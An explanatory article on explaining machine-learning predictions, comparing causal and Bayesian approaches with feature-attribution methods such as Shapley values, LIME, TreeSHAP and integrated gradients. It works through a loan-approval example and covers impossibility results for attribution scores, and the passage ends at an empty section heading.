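# Causal and Bayesian explanations of machine-learning predictions, compared with feature attribution

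## The model, the world and the questions an explanation can answer

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an account of why a trained model produced a particular output for a particular case. Lenders, hospitals and regulators want such accounts because many accurate models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow. Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by giving each input a number for its share in it. The best-known versions rely on Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, or on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Causal methods describe what would happen if someone changed something, or what would have happened if something had been different. Bayesian and other probabilistic methods describe how strongly the evidence favors one answer over another, or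 attach a probability to the explanation itself.

These methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction and all be correct, because they often answer different questions. Telling those questions apart requires some terms from causal inference and statistics, and starts with the difference between a model and the world it makes predictions about.

### Two questions that sound alike

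A trained model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x), called the score. Training fits these scores to recorded outcomes. After training, f is fixed, and anyone with access to it can compute its score for any input.

"Why did the model give this score?" is a question about f, while "Why does this outcome happen?" is a question about people, employers and money. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) separate the two by using different symbols for a person's true features and the values that go into the algorithm. These values are normally the same, but an analyst can change an input without changing the person. In this technical sense the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. They also note that the output itself is "not a property of the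 external world".

Different people also tend to ask the two questions. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) contrasts the engineer, who wants to check that a model works as intended, with the scientist, who wants to learn about the world from the data. Their needs can conflict. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) points out that a geneticist looks for every gene that influences a disease, but a model can predict the disease accurately from only some of them. A faithful explanation of that model would satisfy the engineer but mislead the geneticist, because it would leave out the other genes that influence the disease.

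### A loan example

A small invented case makes the gap exact. Half of a bank's applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 90% have a steady job; of those without, 10% do. The degree raises the chance of a job, and nothing else affects both. The bank's model sees both features but uses only one:

score = 0.2 + 0.6 × job

Here "job" is 1 for an applicant with a steady job and 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. What actually drives repayment is different:

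true probability of repayment = 0.15 + 0.5 × degree + 0.2 × job

This second formula is causal: no hidden factor acts on repayment together with the job or the degree.

| Degree | Steady job | Share of applicants | Score | Decision | True repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 0.8 | approve | 0.85 |
| yes | no | 5% | 0.2 | reject | 0.65 |
| no | yes | 5% | 0.8 | approve | 0.35 |
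| no | no | 45% | 0.2 | reject | 0.15 |

Among applicants with a steady job, 90% have a degree, so their repayment rate is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.8. Among those without a steady job, 10% have a degree, so their rate is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model's scores equal these rates, so it is calibrated with respect to the job alone. A bank that compared each score with the repayment rate of the applicants who received it would find nothing wrong.

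Yet the model's coefficient on the job is 0.6, while a job by itself raises the chance of repayment by only 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from the degree, which the formula leaves out and the job input partly stands in for. Job holders are 80 percentage points more likely to have a degree, and a degree raises the chance of repayment by 0.5, so it adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the coefficient.

Every method has to explain the scores of two applicants. Applicant A has a degree and a steady job and scores 0.8. Applicant B has neither and scores 0.2. The average score is 0.5.

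Some researchers treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP, which computes Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. About 42.5% of the papers treated the output as evidence about relationships in the data. To test this practice, the team simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the two tools recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The results often looked fine on average but varied widely, even for models that predicted well. The main cause was correlation between features, which is common in the loan example. Wang and colleagues recommend using these tools to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

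### Seeing, doing and imagining

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. In the loan example, the arrows are degree → job, degree → repayment and job → repayment. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, so the lack of one from repayment to job rules out repaying a loan as a cause of getting a job. The score has a separate graph, in which the only arrow runs from the job input to the score.

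A structural causal model, or SCM, adds the machinery behind the arrows. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts:

- background variables, which factors outside the model determine;
- the variables of interest, such as degree, job and repayment;
- one function for each of those variables, which computes it from its direct causes and its background variables;
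- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In the loan case, the function for the job would take the degree and unrecorded influences, such as health or the local labor market, and return 1 or 0.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how intervening differs from observing. The chance that the dice show equal numbers is 1/6. Observing that their sum is 2 raises this chance to 1, because both dice must show a one. If someone instead intervenes by reporting the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the chance stays at 1/6.

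The difference can reverse a conclusion, as in a constructed medical example from the same work. Of the patients who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. Doctors mostly prescribed it for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. These people do well on the drug, while everyone else who takes it dies.

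A counterfactual describes how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. In this example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. No experiment can measure this, because nobody can treat those patients now. The number comes from the SCM, where what happened to a patient is evidence about that patient's background variables, which stay the same in the imagined case.

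Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to formalize these ideas, arranged them in three levels, often called the ladder of causation.

| Level | Form of the question | In the loan example | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X suggest about Y? | How often do applicants with a steady job repay? | Records |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if someone sets X? | How many would repay if a program gave every applicant a steady job? | An experiment, or records plus a suitable causal graph |
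| Counterfactual | What would Y have been in this same case? | This borrower had no job and defaulted. Would she have repaid with one? | Assumptions about the functions themselves |

Evidence at one level, however much there is, almost never settles questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one whose levels collapse into each other. In one of their examples, a treatment does nothing in world one, and half of all patients recover regardless. In world two, half the patients recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. The two worlds produce identical records if half of each group receives the treatment, and every randomized trial in either world shows 50% recovering in each arm. But a patient who received the treatment and died would have died anyway in world one, whereas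 in world two she would have recovered without it.

That result limits which questions about the world can be answered. Questions about f are much easier to answer because the analyst has the function. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, restates that when an SCM is fully known, every quantity at all three levels can be calculated. An analyst who wants to know what the loan model would have returned for a different input can run the model on that input.

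The advantage is easy to overestimate. Ticking "degree" on applicant B's form leaves the score at 0.2. If B actually earned a degree, B would probably also find a steady job, which f does use, so the score could change. Both results answer the question "what if B had a degree?", but the second depends on how degrees lead to jobs, and f contains no information about that. The loan example as stated doesn't fully determine the second answer for B either, because it specifies the arrows and probabilities, which are enough for the first two levels, but not the functions.

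Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that questions about explanation are causal questions, even when they don't look like it. Answering "Why are most successful applicants male?" requires the SCM of the world, while answering a question about feature weights requires the SCM of the model. Karimi also proves that the true SCM is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers. The proof of necessity depends heavily on two premises. An answer counts as accurate and complete only if it matches the true SCM, and the questions on Karimi's list are assumed to be enough to distinguish any two SCMs. Karimi presents the theorem as an ideal to approximate, and grants that correlation-based explanations may suffice for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. That seems right, since the engineer at the bank can notice that the formula omits the degree without a theory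 of the labor market.

Under some conditions an experiment on the model does reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the simplest such experiment: switch one feature from 0 to 1, hold the other inputs fixed and record how the prediction changes. In general the change reflects association only. A model trained on summer data may predict more drownings when someone raises the ice-cream sales in its input, although ice cream drowns nobody. But suppose that

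- the independences in the data match those in the true causal graph;
- the model reproduces exactly the probability of the outcome given all the features;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

Then the average change is non-zero precisely for the direct causes of the outcome. The loan model breaks the condition on exact probabilities. Its probability of repayment is correct given the job alone but incorrect given both the job and the degree, so the experiment misses the degree, the stronger of the two causes. Cheng and colleagues also rule out any causal reading if the outcome has an unrecorded cause with no recorded parent or effect among the features.

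### Beliefs, targets and what data can settle

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over something unknown before the data arrive, and turn it into a posterior, the distribution after updating on the data. Suppose a loan officer has not yet seen whether an applicant has a degree. The prior probability is 0.5. The officer then learns that the applicant has a steady job, and Bayes' rule gives

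(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Given the applicant's job, the posterior probability that they have a degree is 0.9. Learning about the job changed this probability without changing anything about the applicant. The job is evidence of the degree but does not cause it, and much confusion about probabilistic explanations comes from mistaking evidence for a cause. The unknown quantity in a Bayesian analysis can also be a causal effect or the number that an attribution method reports.

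For any method, it helps to ask which quantity, or estimand, it is meant to estimate. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if it could be computed exactly, and distinguishes it from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. In the loan example, the estimand could be the average effect of a steady job on repayment, which is the repayment rate if everyone had a job minus the rate if no one did. Comparing the repayment rates of job holders and everyone else gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is a valid value for a different estimand, the association between having a steady job and repaying.

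Identification is the condition under which data and stated assumptions fix one value of the estimand. Here the graph supplies it. The degree influences both the job and repayment, so the analyst computes the repayment rate separately for each level of education and then averages using the shares in the whole population:

P(repay | do(job = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.6

P(repay | do(job = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.4

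The effect is 0.2, the coefficient in the true formula. Every number on the right-hand side comes from ordinary records, so no experiment that assigns people jobs is needed. This equation is the adjustment formula, which is valid here because the degree is the only common cause of the job and repayment.

When treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause, the same calculation can give a wrong answer that observational data alone cannot correct. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two SCMs that share a causal graph, with an unrecorded factor affecting both treatment and outcome, and that generate exactly the same observational data. Setting the treatment to 1 produces the outcome with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. A larger sample would not help distinguish them. The extra assumptions needed have to come from outside the records, and Yang and Bareinboim show that graphical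 models that can be used to answer more ambitious questions encode stronger assumptions, which are harder to test.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on explanation methods often promise guarantees, and the word covers at least three different things.

An axiom is a property that a method's attributions have by construction. Completeness, for example, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline, the reference against which the method compares it. For applicant A, with the average score as baseline, they must add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such a claim as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about any dataset, and count that as a strength because it holds on every benchmark. It is also a limit, because infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 0.3, and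 the property would hold just as well if the bank had trained its model on meaningless data. Further axioms can narrow the choice to one pair, but only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

An identification result shows that a quantity computed from data equals a causal effect, provided certain assumptions hold. If the loan graph is right, 0.2 is the effect of a job on repayment. If unrecorded family wealth helps people both to find work and to repay, the adjustment still gives 0.2 from the same records, but the true effect may differ. The result also applies to the population, so the bank's estimate from a few hundred applicants would differ somewhat from 0.2 even if the graph were right.

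A probability bound limits how often a statement fails. For example, a method might certify that at least 95% of applicants would get the same decision if certain features were held fixed. That figure depends on the distribution of the other features, so it can hold for last year's applicants and fail for those who apply in a recession. A 95% Bayesian credible interval instead gives a range that contains an unknown quantity with 95% posterior probability, given the model and the prior.

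Such a probability does not make up for missing identification. If an analyst starts with even odds on the two SCMs that give 5/8 and 1/4, the posterior odds will still be even after a million records, because both SCMs predict the records equally well.

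## How Shapley values and gradients assign credit to features

Applicant A's score is 0.3 above the average, and a feature attribution has to split that 0.3 between the degree and the job. Shapley values split it by comparing the score with and without each feature, while gradient methods use the slope of the score. Both results depend heavily on what the analyst compares applicant A with.

### Features as players

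In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a prediction, the analyst treats the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A game can go ahead with some players absent, but most models need a value for every input. So for each subset S of the features, the analyst has to supply a value function v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known or set.

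A common choice keeps the features in S at the applicant's own values and draws the others from the population, regardless of the known ones. The result is the marginal Shapley value, which software often calls "interventional". For applicant A:

- v(nothing) = 0.5, the average score;
- v(degree) = 0.5, because the model ignores the degree and half the population has a job;
- v(job) = 0.8;
- v(degree and job) = 0.8.

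The Shapley calculation then adds the features one at a time. If the degree comes first, the expected score stays at 0.5, and the job then raises it by 0.3. If the job comes first, it again adds 0.3 and the degree adds nothing. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orderings, which here is 0 for the degree and 0.3 for the job. The same calculation for applicant B gives 0 for the degree and −0.3 for the job.

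The order makes no difference here because the loan formula has no interaction between its inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example where it does. A model gives patients a risk of 80 if they have both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, adding the first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and adding the second raises it from 40 to 80. Each symptom therefore contributes 20 when added first and 40 when added second, which averages to 30. When the team asked 34 online participants to divide the 60 points above the average between the two symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split.

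For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is what the feature adds to S. The first is the probability that, in a random ordering, exactly the members of S come before feature i. With two features it is 1/2 for each set.

### What the axioms single out

Shapley's rule has four properties:

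- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(nothing). This is the completeness property under its game-theory name.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal attributions.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

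No rule other than the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which begins with games whose payoff is 1 if everyone in some group is present and 0 otherwise. The null-player axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency then split the 1 equally within the group. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the credit in all other games. In the disease example, the 60 points consist of 20 for the fever, 20 for the cough and 20 for having both. Splitting the last 20 equally gives each symptom 30.

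Dropping an axiom allows other rules for assigning credit. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that the contributions along any single ordering of the features already add up to the total. An analyst could therefore favor some orderings over others and lose only the symmetry axiom.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and made Shapley values popular in machine learning. It replaced the classic axioms with local accuracy (another name for efficiency), missingness (absent features get zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that these conditions made symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi,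 2019) gives a counterexample in which the model multiplies three interchangeable features. Adding the features in one fixed order satisfies all three conditions but gives practically all the credit to the last feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) restores symmetry and proves the theorem in full. The error doesn't affect the formula, so SHAP users don't need to recompute anything.

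Consistency excludes some methods that people have used, such as an older method for decision trees that credits features in the order in which the tree splits on them. In the disease example, where the tree splits on fever first, this method gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Suppose the model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and the tree therefore splits on cough first. The cough's credit drops from 40 to 25, even though the model now relies on it more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

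These axioms constrain how v is divided but do not determine v. Sundararajan and Najmi can therefore list many Shapley values for the same prediction, each unique given its value function. An analyst could take the missing features from one fixed baseline applicant, draw them from applicants who share the known values, or model how the known features would affect the missing ones. The last two options can give the degree some credit even though the loan model ignores it. This breaks no axiom, because a null player is a feature that adds nothing to v, and a feature can add something to v even if f does not use it.

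The bank must also choose which output to explain. If it explains its decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.5 and applicant A's job gets 0.5. If it explains the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), the average is 0 and the job gets about 1.39. These attributions differ only in scale because the example is so simple. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, find that in larger models, switching between probability, log-odds and decision can change an attribution's sign and which feature ranks first.

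### Getting around 2^d evaluations

The formula uses v(S) for every set S of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Two features have 4 sets, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Even a single v(S) can take a lot of computation, since the marginal version averages the model's output over many background cases. For some models there is probably no general shortcut. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that exact computation can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

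A simple way to approximate a feature's Shapley value is to average its contribution over a random sample of orderings. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

Regression usually makes better use of each model run, and the idea comes from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It works as follows:

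1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random subset of its features switched off. For text, this means deleting words; for images, graying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features to the outputs, using those weights. Its coefficients are the explanation.

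Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a quirk of the dataset that was not visible from the accuracy figure.

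A linear fit can be poor if the model curves sharply even near the input. Large errors on the altered copies suggest this problem. For the loan model, the fit is perfect however the copies are weighted, and the degree gets 0. The job gets 0.6 if "switched off" means setting it to 0, but 0.3 if it means setting it to the average of 0.5. LIME's scores therefore also depend on a baseline, which is the value that replaces a removed feature.

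KernelSHAP is the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee prove that if a set of s features out of d gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size, then the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With four features, a set of one or three gets weight 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. The empty and full sets get infinite weight. In practice, that means the fitted line has to match v exactly at both ends, which guarantees efficiency.

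KernelSHAP samples sets of features because fitting all 2^d of them would take no less computation than the exact calculation. The estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, which *Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates with a four-feature case. But *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that practical samples are often orders of magnitude smaller than 2^d, so this convergence alone is a poor guide to the error in a given run. Sampling each set together with its complement makes the estimates much more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that the paired samples give the same answer as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features.

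KernelSHAP's algorithm also doesn't match its definition. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the definition draws missing features from cases that share the known values, while the algorithm draws them from the population. Users therefore get estimates of marginal Shapley values.

For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling. Lundberg, Erion and Lee start with a slow method for calculating v(S) for one tree. At each split, the method follows the applicant's branch if the feature is in S. Otherwise it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. It then adds up the weighted values of the leaves. Repeating this for every set would take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and records what proportion of the sets of each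 size reaches each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on set size. For T trees with up to L leaves, depth D and M features, the running time falls from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D². In the team's test, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

Linearity lets TreeSHAP add the results across trees. The loan model can be written as a tree with one split, on the job, and TreeSHAP then returns 0 and 0.3 for applicant A.

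According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), some versions of TreeSHAP fill in missing feature values from a background dataset instead of weighting each branch by its share of the training data, and the two methods can disagree when features are correlated. Analysts also train trees to imitate another kind of model and then run TreeSHAP on those trees, but the resulting values are exact only for the trees, not for the original model.

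### Slopes and paths

Gradient saliency is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as input i changes. It doesn't use sets of features, and for a neural network one backward pass computes it for every input. Applying it to the loan model requires treating the inputs as continuous, so that the formula also covers values between having no job and having one. The gradient is then 0 for the degree and 0.6 for the job.

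The gradient is the same for applicant B, whom the bank rejects. It describes how the score responds to small changes, but it doesn't divide B's score of 0.2 among the features. Its size also depends on units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000.

Gradients have a different problem in flat regions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1. The bank's decision is also flat except for a jump at a score of 0.5, so its gradient is zero for both applicants.

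Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes between a baseline x′ and the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is how far that feature moves. In the flat-region example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

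The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over a very short step, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding these changes over the whole path gives the total difference. This requires a continuous function with usable slopes, which excludes decision trees because their outputs jump. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation model took 100 to 1,000.

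Integrated gradients are closely related to Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's move from baseline to input into many tiny moves and treat each one as a player. As the moves get smaller, the Shapley values of this larger game, added up by feature, approach the integrated gradients for any smooth function. Ordinary Shapley values move each feature from baseline to input in a single step, which can give a different result. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), integrated gradients assign 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values assign 170 and 46. Both splits add up to the total change of 216, and asking which is fairer seems to mean little without a further principle for sharing interactions.

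Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness and linearity. They took the theorem from research on cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that it doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, because costs never fall as demand rises, while a network's output can go up or down. When the function can decrease, methods using paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. The claim holds if a further axiom forbids negative attributions for functions that never decrease. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from other sets of axioms.

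### What the baseline does

For applicant A, integrated gradients assign 0 to the degree and 0.6 to the job when the baseline is (0, 0), meaning no degree and no job. When the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), the population average, they assign 0 and 0.3. The results differ because the attributions add up to the difference between A's score and the baseline's score, which is 0.6 for the first baseline and 0.3 for the second.

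| Method | Compared with | A: degree | A: job | B: degree | B: job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Whole population | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Gradient | Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

With baseline (0, 0), every feature of applicant B gets zero credit because B is the baseline. This is useless to an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down. Image models have the same problem. A black image is a common baseline, and Lundstrom and colleagues point out that every black pixel then gets zero credit, even if the model uses the black pixels to recognize a blackbird.

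Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. Loan applications have no obvious equivalent. A baseline with neither a degree nor a job describes 45% of actual applicants, and a baseline at the average, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't match any applicant.

For lending, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the purpose of the explanation. If a rejected applicant wants to know about things they can change, the baseline can have the same age and other fixed characteristics as the applicant, so those features get zero credit. This makes the explanation more relevant, but someone has to choose the baseline and explain the choice.

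Because the loan model is linear, changing the baseline only rescales the job's share or reverses its sign. When features interact, changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature 1/2, but with a baseline of (1, 0), they give the first feature 0 and the second 1.

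### What the methods need and what they promise

KernelSHAP and LIME only require running the model on inputs the analyst chooses, so an outside auditor could use them without seeing the code. TreeSHAP requires the trees, plus training counts or background data. Gradients and integrated gradients require the model's derivatives. Of these methods, only plain gradients need no baseline or other stand-in for missing features.

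The axioms guarantee arithmetic properties of the attributions. Exact marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and they assign zero to any input that f ignores. If a lender averages several models, the averaged model's attributions are the average of the individual models' attributions. LIME, with its original weights, doesn't guarantee that its coefficients add up to the prediction.

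Using too few steps with integrated gradients usually leaves a gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in scores, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until the two roughly match. The same check can't show whether KernelSHAP has sampled enough sets to divide the credit accurately, because KernelSHAP forces the attributions to add up to the correct total even when it has sampled far too few.

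## What an attribution score does not reveal about the model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, using attribution scores to predict how a model will behave can be no more reliable than guessing. A positive score for income need not mean that a higher income would raise the output, and a score of zero need not mean that changing the feature would make no difference. Many people make these inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival.

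### Equal attributions, opposite behavior

Suppose an applicant who earns $40,000 applies to three lenders, whose models use only income. Straight lines connect each model's scores in this table, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| | Score at $0 | At $30,000 | At $40,000 | At $50,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
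| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Income therefore has an attribution of 0.3 under both Model 1 and Model 2, although a raise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt under Model 2. Model 3 is identical to Model 1 for incomes between $30,000 and $50,000, but its attribution has the opposite sign because of the score it assigns to people with no income. If Model 3 scored those people at 0.5, the attribution would be zero, even though a raise would still help the applicant.

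The theorem extends this to every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in Shapley's axioms. It means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify.

Bilodeau and colleagues set the problem up as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about what the model does when feature j moves by up to δ. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the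 alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every possible test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which add up to the maximum of 1. A rule that correctly identifies every falling model has a sensitivity of 1, so its specificity must be 0, and there are rising models that it almost always gets wrong.

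The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest. If the baseline is the training data, one suitable training case is enough.
- The class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can represent such functions.

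The proof constructs models much like those in the table. It fixes the function near the input and attaches a straight line with an adjustable slope outside that range. Changing the slope changes the average output over the baseline, and therefore the attribution, without affecting the model's behavior near the input. The right slope can give the feature any attribution, so a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can have the same attribution. Any test that uses only the attribution rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be a sum of such functions.

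A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models from a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. The model's output at the input is a − 1 and its average output over the baseline is 0.64a, so the attribution is the difference, 0.36a − 1. With a = 1, the slope is +1 but the attribution is −0.64. The signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

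More generally, the paper proves that for any n of at least 2, the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that the average baseline input is 0, which matters a lot. If the baseline in the example above is always 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test inputs. To find the right answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on the altered inputs. They then tried to recover two of these answers from the attributions alone:

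- **Recourse:** does the output tend to be higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- **Spurious features:** does the output vary unusually strongly with this feature, more than it does for about 80% of features?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, so this result does not show whether a method can pick out the right region of an image.

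The recourse result also partly reflects how the team used the scores. Their rule predicts a rise when the attribution exceeds a threshold, regardless of whether the input lies above or below the baseline. This rule would fail even on the bank's linear model, where applicant B's job has an attribution of −0.3 although getting a job would raise B's score. A user who knew that B's value of 0 is 0.5 below the average could divide −0.3 by −0.5 to get the correct slope, 0.6. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, which fits this explanation because no input can lie below the minimum. The theorem does not depend on this particular rule, since it covers every rule, including those that take the input and baseline into account.

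### Slopes and direct queries

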